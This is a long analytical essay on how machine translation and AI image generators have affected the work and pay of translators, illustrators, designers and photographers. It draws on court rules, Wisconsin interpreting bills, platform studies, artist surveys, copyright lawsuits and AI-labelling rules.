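Courts have some of the strongest reasons to require human translators and interpreters, and the pressure to relax the rules comes mostly from cost. The American Bar Association, which represents lawyers, cautioned courts against machine translation in standards first published in 2012, but these are professional advice and judges do not always follow them. In 2017, a court in New York ruled on a motion supported by Polish documents that the plaintiffs had not translated, and used Google Translate to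 confirm some of the statements in them. It could have refused to consider the documents until the plaintiffs supplied a human translation.

Courts can also exclude evidence that police obtained through a bad translation. When police search a car with the driver's consent, the search may be lawful only if the driver understood the question. If a judge decides that a translation app did not get the question across, the judge can rule the search unlawful. Police therefore have a reason to carry professionally translated consent forms, even if no rule requires them.

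The Wisconsin Legislature's *Senate Bill 295* (2025), introduced that May, would have allowed courts to use AI or other machine-assisted translation instead of human interpreters. It would also have allowed interpreting by telephone or video in criminal trials. LegiScan's *WI AB292* (2025) lists 23 Republican sponsors for a matching bill in the Assembly, the state's lower house.

Other Republicans proposed a broader bill that would have made English the official state language and allowed AI tools to replace appointed interpreters, according to LegiScan's *WI AB377* (2025). LegiScan's *WI SB357* records the Senate version. According to Slator's *Wisconsin Bill Proposes English as State Language, and Allows AI Court Interpreting*, the bill would also have let state agencies use AI where they now have to provide interpreting. It did not define the tools or explain how to decide when one could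 replace a person. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Legal Groups Warn AI Court Interpreters Could Jeopardize Rights* (2026) reported that supporters of AI in the courts argued it would save money, while legal groups warned that errors could send people to jail unfairly.

All four bills failed on March 23, 2026. The records cite the same Senate resolution for each, which suggests that the bills ran out of time rather than being voted down individually. The broader Assembly bill is listed as "failed to concur", the term for a bill that only one house has passed, so it probably passed the Assembly. Sponsors can reintroduce the proposals when a new legislature meets in 2027.

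Requiring a human to review machine translation would be a poor compromise in a courtroom. A translator can correct a contract before anyone signs it, but jurors hear the software's translation of a witness's answer immediately. Someone with an interpreter's skills would have to listen throughout and interrupt to correct mistakes, so the court would save very little.

The Social Security Administration (2012) also requires its authorised translators to judge whether a foreign document is genuine, and whether its format and certification are right for the period when it was issued. They send suspicious documents to a specialist unit. This duty protects the translators' work because it goes beyond translation. Software could draft the English text of a 1950s marriage certificate in seconds, but the translator would still have to spend time examining the certificate.

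### Whether high stakes are enough without a rule

Many large public bodies use human translators for texts where mistakes are dangerous only when forced to, so high stakes alone do not protect translators. Axios' *Trump's English-only order* (2025) reports that Virginia's health department faced a civil rights lawsuit in 2021 for using Google Translate for Covid information. At one point, the Spanish version said that the vaccine was not necessary. One professional translation would have served every Spanish speaker in the state.

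Britain's National Health Service advises staff to avoid machine translation, but a third of the British public service workers Vieira surveyed had used it at work. Some were pharmacists and doctors who used it to explain doses, and 21 people mentioned using it to obtain consent, without being asked about consent. A government minister has said that the vast majority of AI systems, including machine translation, are best regulated where people use them. In practice, this leaves nurses and pharmacists to decide whether to use machine translation while a patient waits.

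These workers can't easily tell when the software is wrong. In British English, to "section" someone means to detain them in hospital under the Mental Health Act. In late 2024, Google Translate translated "to section you" into Portuguese as "to dry you". GPT-4 did much better, with a phrase that meant involuntary admission. But Brazilian law distinguishes between admissions requested by a relative and those ordered by a judge, so a Brazilian patient could still have misunderstood who had decided to detain them.

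The European Union has much stronger reasons to keep translators. Its laws are equally valid in all 24 official languages, so each translation has the force of law, and a mistake in one can change people's rights. An American agency can tell readers to rely on the English version, but the EU can't do the same for its legislation.

The Irish Times' *‘The focus is finding people from Ireland’* (2026) reported in October that EU institutions were still recruiting English translators, and the European Parliament had just held a careers event in Dublin. Since Britain left the EU, Ireland is the obvious place to look for native English speakers. But it also has the lowest proportion of secondary school students who study two or more foreign languages, so the search will be difficult. The shortage may therefore reflect how few people qualify, and it does not show that the EU needs more translators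 overall.

In January 2026, CNN reported that a freelancer who translated for the EU had lost about 70 percent of his income. One person's income can fall for many reasons, but his loss is consistent with the recruitment drive. An institution needs enough staff to take responsibility for its final texts, and if software helps them work faster, they can translate more themselves and send less to freelancers. Under the upmarket claim, both groups would count as high-stakes translators, although only the staff have much security.

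A rule that requires human translators does not guarantee them good pay either. The Irish Times' *Translators complain of ‘ridiculous’ pay and conditions while providing services to State* (November 2026) reported that translators who work for the Irish state can earn as little as €11 for a day if a court postpones a case at short notice. As in Britain, the person who needs the translator does not set the pay. The translator has also kept the day free and probably can't find other work for it after the postponement.

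## What has happened to illustrators, designers and photographers

The account's third claim is that people who make images for a living will have the same experience as translators. Image generators have been public for only about four years, compared with two decades for Google Translate, and most research on image generators covers their first year or two.

### What image generators do and who uses them

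The image generators DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public between July and September 2022 and could produce a picture within seconds. In October the American company NovelAI began offering a generator trained on anime for as little as $10 a month. The early systems could not reliably give a character the same hair or clothes in two pictures. Newer ones are much better at this and also let users edit a photograph by describing the change they want.

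The biggest surge in casual use came on March 25, 2025, when OpenAI built a new generator into ChatGPT. People used it to redraw their photos in the style of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had gained a million users in the previous hour. On Pixiv, a Japanese site where people share anime and comic art, AI already accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations in November 2022, a month after NovelAI's launch.

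### New demand or replaced commissions

Most casual image-making probably doesn't replace paid work, for the same reason that most casual translation doesn't. Few people who turn a holiday photo into a cartoon would have paid an illustrator to draw it. Image-making overlaps more with paid work when the picture has a commercial use, such as a logo for a café.

The best evidence of new demand comes from the leak of NovelAI's image generator. Hackers released the software on October 6, 2022, and anyone could then run it for free. It spread quickly in China, where people had had little access to image generators. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied 197,068 orders on the country's leading art-commission platform, where customers post a brief and a budget and freelance artists take the job. Because the software drew only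 anime, the study compared orders for anime characters with orders for wallpaper images before and after the leak.

The study reports that the average price of anime characters fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent. These cannot all be ordinary percentages, since 2.21 times as many orders at 36 percent of the old price would bring in 20 percent less revenue. The figures are consistent if they are differences in logarithms (1.21 − 0.64 = 0.57). In that case, the price fell by about 47 percent, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75 percent.

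Most of the growth was in cheap personal orders. The price and number of commercial orders stayed fairly stable. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 percent of the orders after it, although they may have used the software themselves.

The implied price elasticity is about 1.9 (1.21 ÷ 0.64), well above the 1.36 at which the translators in the earlier example kept all their hours, so demand for cheap art may respond to price more than demand for translation does. But the average price fell partly because small jobs made up more of the total, so the elasticity is a rough guess. Nobody recorded how long the artists spent on each order, so their hourly pay could have risen or fallen. The data stop less than five months after the leak, when people still had to install the software themselves. Customers who paid an artist for a cheap portrait in early 2023 can now get one from a chatbot.

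### Job posts and earnings on freelance platforms

On international freelance platforms, where many of the clients are businesses, researchers found losses, but they disagree about the size.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, collected 1.4 million job posts from a large platform between July 2021 and July 2023. They used a difference-in-differences design, like the studies of freelance translators, to compare graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio services and video services, which they expected AI to affect less. In the year after the image generators' release, posts for image work fell by 17 percent relative to the other jobs, with graphic design down 18 percent and 3D modelling down 16 percent. Three other statistical methods gave overall falls of 10 to 16 percent, and one of the three showed no clear fall in 3D modelling.

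The counts in the same paper suggest that the total number of jobs changed much less. For every 100 posts in the comparison categories, the platform had about 227 image posts before the generators arrived and 224 afterwards. The main estimate gives a country with a few posts the same weight as one with thousands, and gives audio services, a tiny category, the same weight as data entry. The 17 percent figure therefore describes the average country better than it describes the platform as a whole.

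Job posts also don't measure hiring directly, and Demirci and her co-authors mention that employers on the platform may fill as few as a quarter of them. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) instead measures completed hiring, using the work histories of about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. After the image generators appeared, freelancers who offered design, image editing and art took 2.1 percent fewer jobs a month than other freelancers and earned 5.2 percent less.

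Hui and colleagues probably understate these losses, for two reasons. They start the "after" period in April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, though Demirci and colleagues date the first public release to July. Their data also include only people who still had an active profile in April 2023, so anyone who had given up and closed their account is missing.

A third study, *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that the first image generators had little effect on image-related jobs, although it reported steep losses in work exposed to ChatGPT. The researchers suggested that the image tools were not yet powerful or general enough to matter for many of these jobs.

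These three results are compatible with a modest early loss, concentrated in some places and kinds of work. They all come from before mid-2023, so they cannot show the effects of today's software. Demirci told Marketplace that her team had measured only the market's early response.

### A stock-image marketplace that let AI in

The most detailed evidence on who left comes from stock images, ready-made pictures that companies and news sites license instead of commissioning their own. In December 2022, one of the largest stock-image platforms announced that it would accept AI-generated pictures if sellers labelled them. It kept them out of "branded" categories, which cover pictures of real brands and pictures used for news. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, could therefore compare 1,446 search terms where AI pictures could compete, such as "tennis ball", with 395 where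 they could not, such as the names of shops and fashion houses.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the newest estimates.

| | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |

Buyers bought many more pictures in total, so AI created new demand. It also took sales from human artists, and Goldberg and Lam conclude that buyers treat AI-generated and human-made pictures as substitutes.

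Human artists' sales and the number of human artists fell by almost the same proportion, so average sales per artist hardly changed (0.72 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.01), but average uploads per artist rose by about 20 percent (0.85 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 1.20). The artists who left had probably been selling less than average. If so, those who stayed sold less than they used to, and may have worked harder for those sales.

Goldberg and Lam believe that weaker artists left first, because the average quality of the human-made pictures rose slightly. They measured quality with a program trained on pictures uploaded before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, it identifies the one that sold about 72 percent of the time. It cannot recognise good work of a kind that nobody had bought before, so some of the "low-quality" artists who left may have made unusual work rather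 than bad work.

The platform put its new policy into effect about six months after announcing it, and in those months the number of active human artists had already fallen by about 16 percent compared with the branded categories. Those who left could not yet have lost sales to AI pictures on the site, but some may have expected to. Others may have objected to the policy or lost buyers who were making pictures elsewhere.

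### Art-sharing sites

*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* helps to separate these explanations by comparing two Chinese sites where artists post their work. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI art. The researchers argue that artists were responding more to what each policy implied about their future on the site than to the tool or the ban itself. This would explain why stock artists left before the competition arrived.

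Competition matters too. Kim, Jin and Lee studied everything posted on Pixiv from April 2021 to March 2023 and compared 675,000 illustrators with 60,000 comic artists. They chose comic artists for comparison because a comic character must look the same in every panel, which NovelAI could not manage. Just after NovelAI launched, AI made only 4 percent of the comics on the site, compared with 22 percent of the illustrations.

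Illustrators posted 10.1 percent fewer works than they would have if they had followed the comic artists' trend. The decline was larger among those who mostly drew characters from a franchise, such as a popular game, that AI users had flooded with images. Viewers also bookmarked fewer of the illustrators' pictures. Pixiv artists earn money by turning viewers into paying subscribers, so bookmarks are an early sign of income. Kim and colleagues have no data on earnings, however.

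The output of illustrators who advertised paid work fell slightly less than that of illustrators who drew for pleasure. Their estimated loss was larger, at 14.3 percent against 9.4 percent, because they were compared with comic artists who also advertised paid work, and that group had increased its output.

Fewer than 0.5 percent of established artists made most of their later posts with AI, although Pixiv cannot detect an artist who uses AI only for a first sketch. Illustrators who joined after the launch produced about 90 percent of the AI pictures, and those newcomers posted 15 works a month on average, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. On the Chinese commission platform, where customers pay in advance and want an artist with a record, newcomers had won only 3 percent of orders.

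### What artists report

In the Society of Authors' January 2024 survey, described earlier, 26 percent of illustrators said they had lost work to generative AI, compared with 36 percent of translators. Of the illustrators, 37 percent said it had lowered their income.

Photographers report more losses. The Association of Photographers, a British professional body with about 3,000 members, surveyed them in two successive years, and about 600 responded in 2026. In both years, 58 percent of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to AI. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) adds that the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900 in a year.

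Yet PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that the same photographers' income rose by 10 percent over the year, even as commissions fell. They may have found other work or raised their fees. Photographers can take their income from their accounts, but they have to guess how much income they lost to AI, and a few very large guesses could have pushed up the average loss. Photographers who had closed their businesses had probably left the association, so the income figure would leave them out.

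The organisations that run these surveys are also campaigning on AI. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a joint report in which the Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers, the Association of Illustrators and others call on the British government to protect creators. As with the translators, members who had lost work had more reason to reply to the surveys.

A Japanese survey gives milder results. The newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association questioned about 300 illustrators, comic artists and other visual creators in March and April 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22 percent said AI had reduced their income over the past year, 9 percent said their income had risen, and 49 percent saw no change. A fifth of those who lost income, about 13 people or 4 percent of all respondents, had lost at least half their sales. When asked about causes,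 40 percent said clients had replaced orders with AI, and 24 percent blamed competitors who used it.

### Employment and earnings data

Surveys of this kind leave out most of the occupation, and official data should be better. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (2026), by the economist Christos Makridis, uses American federal labour statistics and Gallup surveys. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, Makridis writes that he found little evidence so far that AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings.

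*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* (Makridis, 2026) covers artistic occupations in general, so illustrators could have done badly while other artists did well. Earnings may also be slow to reflect a fall in demand, because clients who need fewer pictures can stop commissioning them while the artists who still have work earn what they always did. The paper therefore examines employment and contracting as well as wages. Makridis calls himself optimistic, but he says in *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) that his data cover the early days of the technology.

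Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compared American job postings from two dates six months apart and found that postings for creative professionals had risen and that more of them listed AI skills. Adobe sells an image generator, and two dates are too few to distinguish a trend from normal variation in hiring. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that job advertisements in China shifted away from skills that AI can easily replace, including design, and towards creativity and problem-solving.

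### Simple and complex work

If image work is moving upmarket, simple jobs should be disappearing faster than complex ones, and artists say that this is happening. One illustrator in the Nikkei survey said that companies had begun to use AI for generic icons and simple designs, and that it could do a four-hour task in less than a tenth of the time. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a designer in Bangladesh said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI can make one in at most 15 minutes. The paper is based on interviews with 30 freelancers, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of the 11 used AI in their work, and seven said that it was replacing human workers.

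Data to confirm this are scarce. The published version of *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) reports that the writing and coding jobs left on the platform were more complex and better paid, but it gives no such results for design. In the 2024 version, employers in writing and coding raised their maximum budgets by 5.7 percent, while the number of skills listed in each post, a measure of complexity, grew by only 0.5 percent.

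On the other sites, some work was protected for different reasons. Comics did better than illustrations on Pixiv because the software could not keep a character's face consistent, though that advantage has been shrinking. On the stock-image platform, human artists lost less ground in pictures of people because sellers must supply a signed release from anyone recognisable, which is awkward for AI users. On the Chinese commission platform, the cheap end of the market grew while commercial work stayed about the same, the opposite of what the upmarket claim predicts.

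### Whether experience helped

Experienced freelancers were no safer. Hui and colleagues compared image freelancers by past earnings, number of jobs, skill level, ratings and hourly rate, and found no measure that protected them. People who had earned more before the generators arrived lost more. The estimates suggest that a freelancer who had earned twice as much as another lost about 0.8 percentage points more jobs and 2.3 points more income. (Hui and colleagues describe the extra loss as 1.1 percent of jobs for every 1 percent of extra earnings. That would leave someone who had earned twice as much with no work at all, so the figures must refer to logarithms.)

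In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, the same researchers present this as a central finding and suggest that AI helps weaker freelancers produce work that looks like that of the best. Their paper calls the evidence only suggestive, because many of the individual estimates could be due to chance. It also offers a simpler explanation, that top freelancers charged more and did not cut their prices when a cheap substitute appeared. More experienced translators also lost more platform work after ChatGPT.

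On Pixiv, the most productive 1 percent of illustrators cut back disproportionately, while in the stock-image study the weaker artists left first. These findings need not conflict, because the stock-image study measures how saleable the pictures were, and the freelance and Pixiv studies measure how much people had earned or posted. A prolific illustrator of generic pictures could be a top earner and still be easy to replace.

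Some artists changed what they made. Goldberg reports that human stock artists moved into niches, away from the kinds of picture that AI users produce in bulk. On Pixiv, the 15 percent of illustrators most exposed to AI began to avoid the subjects that AI users favoured. They also drew characters from more franchises. An artist who used to draw only Pokémon, for example, might add Naruto. This is better evidence of movement than any available for translators, because the researchers followed the same people over time. But most of the movement was not into better-paid work. The stock-image platform charges the same price for every picture, however rare the subject, and on a $30 plan that allows ten downloads the artist gets $1 for each.

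### Whether pay rose for better work

None of these studies shows pay rising for more difficult image work. Commercial clients on the Chinese platform paid about what they had paid before. The 10 percent rise in British photographers' income is the most encouraging figure, but it is not broken down by simple and complex commissions.

An experiment suggests one reason why professionals may struggle to charge more for superior work. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, gave professional illustrators AI assistance. The illustrators reached a decent picture faster, but further effort then improved it much less than it would have without AI. A significant number of them stopped early and accepted lower quality to save time. Illustrators who keep working by hand could gain from this if clients will pay for the final polish, but if clients cannot see the difference,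 the time saved is worth more than the polish.

Artists who use AI may also become harder to tell apart. Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025) summarises research by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, who found that artists became more productive with image generators. The artists' average work became less novel, although their most original work became more so.

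Demand for pictures made without AI is one possible source of better-paid work. In the Nikkei survey, 24 percent of creators said clients had asked them to prove they had not used AI. Nobody has reported whether those clients pay extra.

### What is too recent to judge

The platform studies of jobs and earnings end in 2023, as do the data from Pixiv and the Chinese commission site. They all predate the image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025, which removed the need to install software or learn a specialised tool. Only the surveys and the latest job advertisements cover the period since, and they cannot show what would have happened without the new generator.

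The rise in photographers' reported losses between 2025 and 2026 may be the first sign of AI's effect, or it may come from a change in who answered the survey. In its call for evidence, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators asks British illustrators about lower fees, shorter deadlines and clients who send AI-generated pictures as part of the commission. The last of these resembles post-editing, in which translators correct machine output.

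## Where the comparison between translation and images holds and where it fails

Some translators kept their work because clients could not judge a translation, because a mistake could do serious harm, or because a rule required a person's signature. Illustrators, designers and photographers would need similar protections to follow the same course. Most data on image workers are too old to show whether they have these protections, but the two kinds of work can be compared directly.

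### Judging a picture and judging a translation

A translation is a credence good for anyone who cannot read the language, but most pictures are not. A café owner can see whether she likes a logo, so she has no reason to pay a third person to check it. A mistranslated contract can cost her money years later, but overlooking a difference between a $300 logo and a free one matters little if the logo she chooses pleases her and her customers.

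Many people already struggle to tell AI pictures from human ones. In late 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten asked its readers which of 50 pictures were AI-made; 24 were by well-regarded human artists and 26 were made with image generators. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median reader got 60 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the two pictures readers most often named as their favourite were both AI-made. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were probably better than what a casual user gets.

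Buyers who have to build something with what they buy are harder to please. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’*, reports on CGTrader, a marketplace where architects, game designers and video producers buy 3D models. Between June 2025 and May 2026, AI-generated models made up one in six uploads but only 2.6 percent of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue. Comparing sales with uploads is a little unfair to AI, because the sales presumably include human-made models that had been on the site for years. On average, an AI model sold for roughly 40 percent of the price of a human-made one. About 20 percent of customers had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, and 5 percent had tried one that worked well.

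On the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied, by contrast, AI pictures took sales from human artists. A stock picture only has to look right, while a 3D model has to work in the buyer's game or film. Human modellers keep their advantage over AI only as long as the software makes worse models than they do. CGTrader's chief executive said buyers prefer human work "at least at this point".

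### Pictures that can be wrong

A translation has to match its source text, but most pictures only have to suit someone's taste. However, a news photograph must show the event, a medical illustration must put the artery in the right place, a product picture must match the product, and a construction drawing must fit the building. These are the closest equivalents of legal and medical translation, so image workers who want higher-paid work might look here first.

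Images differ from translations in who can check them, though. Finding a mistranslation takes most of a translator's skill, but a surgeon who has never drawn anything can spot a misplaced artery, and a shop assistant holding the shoe can see that the picture has too many eyelets. In many countries a licensed architect or engineer must approve construction drawings, whoever drew them. When AI drafts such pictures, much of the checking may therefore go to people outside the image trades. Medical illustrators who have studied anatomy could both make and check the pictures, but they would compete for the checking with the doctors who commission them.

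Suppose an online shop uses AI product pictures, 2 percent of them are wrong, and each wrong picture leads to 30 returns that cost the shop $10 each. A check that catches 90 percent of the errors saves an average of $5.40 per picture (0.02 × 0.9 × $300), enough to pay for a few minutes of a shop assistant's time. Hiring a photographer at $50 a picture would make sense only if the software got at least one picture in six wrong, and the shop assistant's check would be cheaper even then.

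News photography is different because no amount of checking can turn a generated picture into a record of an event, which requires someone to have been there with a camera. Better software does not weaken this protection, but it helps photographers only if someone is willing to pay for real photographs.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, tested this with 2,870 British adults. Everyone saw the same article, with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI picture, and some versions carried a credit or an AI label. On average, demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between versions. People remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought the real photograph was AI-made. Demand was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the picture was AI-made, even when it was real. The researchers could not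 assign beliefs at random, so this gap may exist because readers who already distrusted the outlet were quicker to suspect its pictures.

An outlet that pays for real photographs may therefore get little credit from its readers. The readers whom a fake would mislead do not choose who supplies the images, just as patients do not choose who translates a hospital's leaflets.

### Who can own an AI picture

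Copyright gives some clients a reason to involve a person, however good the software gets. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), U.S. copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expression. A person can meet this standard by making creative changes to the output, but not by writing prompts alone.

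On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear computer scientist Stephen Thaler's appeal over copyright in a picture his software had made on its own (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler had named the machine as the author, so his case did not settle how much a person has to contribute for a work to be copyrighted.

Jason Allen's case may do so. His picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", made with Midjourney, won the digital art prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, but the Copyright Office refused to register it. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) explains his argument that the Office applied the wrong legal standard to his extensive work with the software. In a January brief, the U.S. Copyright Office (2026) replied that Allen had picked his favourite from a set of machine-made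 images, which cannot be copyrighted, and then made only modest changes to it. The case was still open in July 2026.

Without copyright, a game studio with a new character or a publisher with a picture book cannot easily stop competitors from copying the pictures. Hiring an artist solves the problem. This need for copyright is the closest thing in image work to a rule that requires a translator, but it protects artists less. A studio can pay an artist to alter an AI draft instead of drawing the character from scratch, which would be the image version of post-editing. Nobody needs to own the picture at the top of a blog post, and trademark law can protect a logo regardless of who drew it. If Allen wins, clients who write detailed prompts may not need an artist at all.

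### Who pays when a picture infringes

Lawsuits over AI have so far created far more work for lawyers than for artists. *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of American cases by ChatGPT Is Eating the World that includes suits over text and music, had reached number 139 by August 31. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new suits that month.

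The artist Sarah Andersen and others sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway in the first copyright case against generative AI companies. At Andersen's request, the hearing on whether a judge can decide the case without a trial has moved from November 2026 to February 17, 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

Film studios have more money for lawsuits. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and the court has since combined their case with one from Warner Bros., according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A September 29, 2026 order requires Midjourney to copy all the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers (PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026)). Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* explains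 that the studios concentrate on what the software produces. Some judges in text cases have found that training can be fair use when the output does not resemble the training material, but that defence is weaker if a generator draws a recognisable Disney character.

Artists without a famous character have a harder time in court. In July 2026 a New York judge dismissed, for now, a freelancer's claim that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his art, because he had not shown that the covers were similar enough to his work (Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*). The same month, a car photography company sued Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 photographs (Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*).

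Even if the artists win, payment for their old work would not by itself bring them new commissions. If settlements and licences cost the image companies $1 billion a year, spread over 10 billion pictures, each picture would cost 10 cents more, which is too little to send a client back to an illustrator. Clients would go back if a court order took the tools off the market, and they might if they feared being sued.

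In 2023 Adobe began offering business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost if someone sues over a picture made with its generator. Much like a translator's signature, an indemnity makes someone responsible for a risk that the buyer cannot assess, but here the software company takes that responsibility. A freelancer can also promise that a picture is original, but one who earns €30,000 a year could not pay a large judgment, so a cautious corporate client may prefer Adobe's promise.

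### Labels and records of origin

Requiring labels on AI pictures could help artists if buyers or viewers dislike the labels. The technology site The Decoder describes a study in which AI-generated advertisements with AI-designed packaging performed best of the versions tested. But when advertisers disclosed the use of AI, the click-through rate in a field test fell by about 31.5 percent.

If an advertisement draws 10,000 clicks worth 50 cents each, the label would cost the advertiser $1,575. An equally effective human-made advertisement, which needs no label, is therefore worth up to that much extra. For an advertisement with 200 clicks, the label costs $31.50, which would pay for little of an illustrator's time. Labelling could therefore protect work on large campaigns but not on small ones.

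Much depends on which pictures need a visible label. The European Union's AI Act requires AI content to be marked, but its duty to tell viewers mainly covers realistic pictures that could pass for real ones, so an obvious cartoon would be exempt. In August 2026 the advertising trade body IAB replaced blanket labelling in its voluntary framework with labels based on risk, and asked advertisers to appoint an "AI Disclosure Lead" (Mobilocard's *Brand and Attention*), which is a new job but one for a compliance officer.

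Records of origin create even less paid work. Under Content Credentials, an open standard that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how a picture was made and changed, at almost no cost. A news photographer could use the record to prove that a picture is real, but websites often strip such data from files, so a missing record does not show that a picture is fake. Readers would also have to notice the record, and many in Adena and colleagues' experiment could not remember where the picture came from.

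### What buyers pay for human work

Some people may want a picture because a person made it, whatever it looks like. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments, with 2,965 people in total, that put different labels on the same pictures. In one, people valued a painting at $148 on average when the label named a human artist and at $112 when it named AI. In the last experiment, the AI label cut the estimated value by 62 percent. Labels affected judgements of price and skill more than how much people liked the picture.

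Horton and colleagues also found that people rated a human painting as more creative after seeing an AI one. The effect on its monetary value was unclear. Its average value rose from $133 to $168 in one experiment, which could be due to chance, and barely changed in another.

People valued a painting by an artist working with AI at $127 less than a human-made one and only $30 more than an AI-made one. The two comparisons come from different groups, but together they suggest that the painting kept about a fifth of the premium that human-made work has over AI-made work.

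These estimates of value are for gallery paintings, and nobody had to pay. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis that pools dozens of results, found a moderate penalty for AI in how people judge a work's meaning, but only a small one in how it looks and feels to them. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found that the preference for human art shows up more reliably when people choose between two works than when they rate each separately. Collectors often make such choices, but magazine readers see illustrations one at a time and don't choose them.

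People may pay a smaller premium for human work than their stated preferences suggest. In an article for Stuff (2025), researchers described an experiment with over 650 people and a short story written by ChatGPT. People said they preferred human writing, but most spent as much time and money on the story when it was labelled as AI's as when it was labelled as a person's. *Valuing AI Art* (Heinrich et al., 2026) registered a better test for art, a series of auctions in June and July 2026 in which some bidders learn whether a person or AI made the work.

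The premium also depends on buyers knowing whether a person made the picture, and they usually have to guess. In the blog's test, people who had chosen a picture as their favourite were 22 percentage points more likely to judge it human-made. Even among readers with the lowest opinion of AI art, at least a third chose an AI-made favourite that they believed was human-made. A seller of AI pictures can therefore collect the premium for human work by not disclosing how they were made.

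Buyers can judge whether a picture pleases them, but its human origin is a credence quality, which they can't verify even after buying, so a trusted certificate could be worth something. The Japanese clients who asked creators to prove they had not used AI may be early customers for such a certificate. But a certificate that anyone could buy would fail for the same reason as the $227 translation title.

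Dolan (2026) reports in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that people judge creative writing more harshly if they believe AI wrote it. Literary translators probably get only a small share of any premium for human work, because readers usually buy a translated novel for its author, who is human whoever translates it. Illustrators whose names do not appear on the advertisement probably get a small share too. The premium should be largest for work that people buy for themselves, such as prints and portraits.

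### How much time there is to adapt

Translators had longer to adjust than illustrators did. Google Translate opened in 2006, sixteen years before ChatGPT was released. Image generators reached the public in mid-2022, and less than three years later, by March 2025, anyone could make and edit pictures inside ChatGPT. It may be fairer to count the translators' time from 2016, when neural systems made free translations fluent, but that still gives them six years, about twice as long as illustrators had.

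The difference matters for anyone who has to retrain. In the earlier example, a translator studied for two years and then needed 12 more to earn back the lost income. A translator who started in 2006 would have recovered the cost by 2020, before language models arrived. One who started in 2016 would have recovered a third of it by the end of 2022. An illustrator who started in 2022 will break even in 2036 if the new speciality lasts that long.

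Illustrators can make smaller changes much faster, as those on Pixiv did when they began drawing characters from more franchises. But everyone else can also make a change that takes a few weeks, so it is unlikely to raise pay for long.

### What would count as evidence

Different findings would support or undermine the claim for each feature of image work.

| Feature | Evidence for an upmarket shift | Evidence against it |
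|---|---|---|
| Visible quality | Clients pay more for complex commissions as simple ones disappear | Clients choose AI pictures for complex work too |
| Correctness | Medical illustrators and news photographers get more work at steady or higher fees | Doctors, engineers and shop staff check AI pictures themselves |
| Ownership and liability | More contracts require human-made pictures, and fees for them rise | Clients rely on indemnities, or pay artists only to retouch AI drafts |
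| Human authorship | Buyers pay extra for proof that a person made the picture | Buyers say they prefer human work but pay the same for either |
| Time | People who retrain earn back the cost | Software reaches the new speciality first |

Europe's labelling duty could provide one of these tests. Researchers could use the eBay study's method to compare spending on human-made advertising inside and outside the European Union, before and after the duty applies. If labels lead advertisers to hire artists again, this spending should rise most for realistic pictures, which need a visible label when made with AI, and hardly at all for cartoons.
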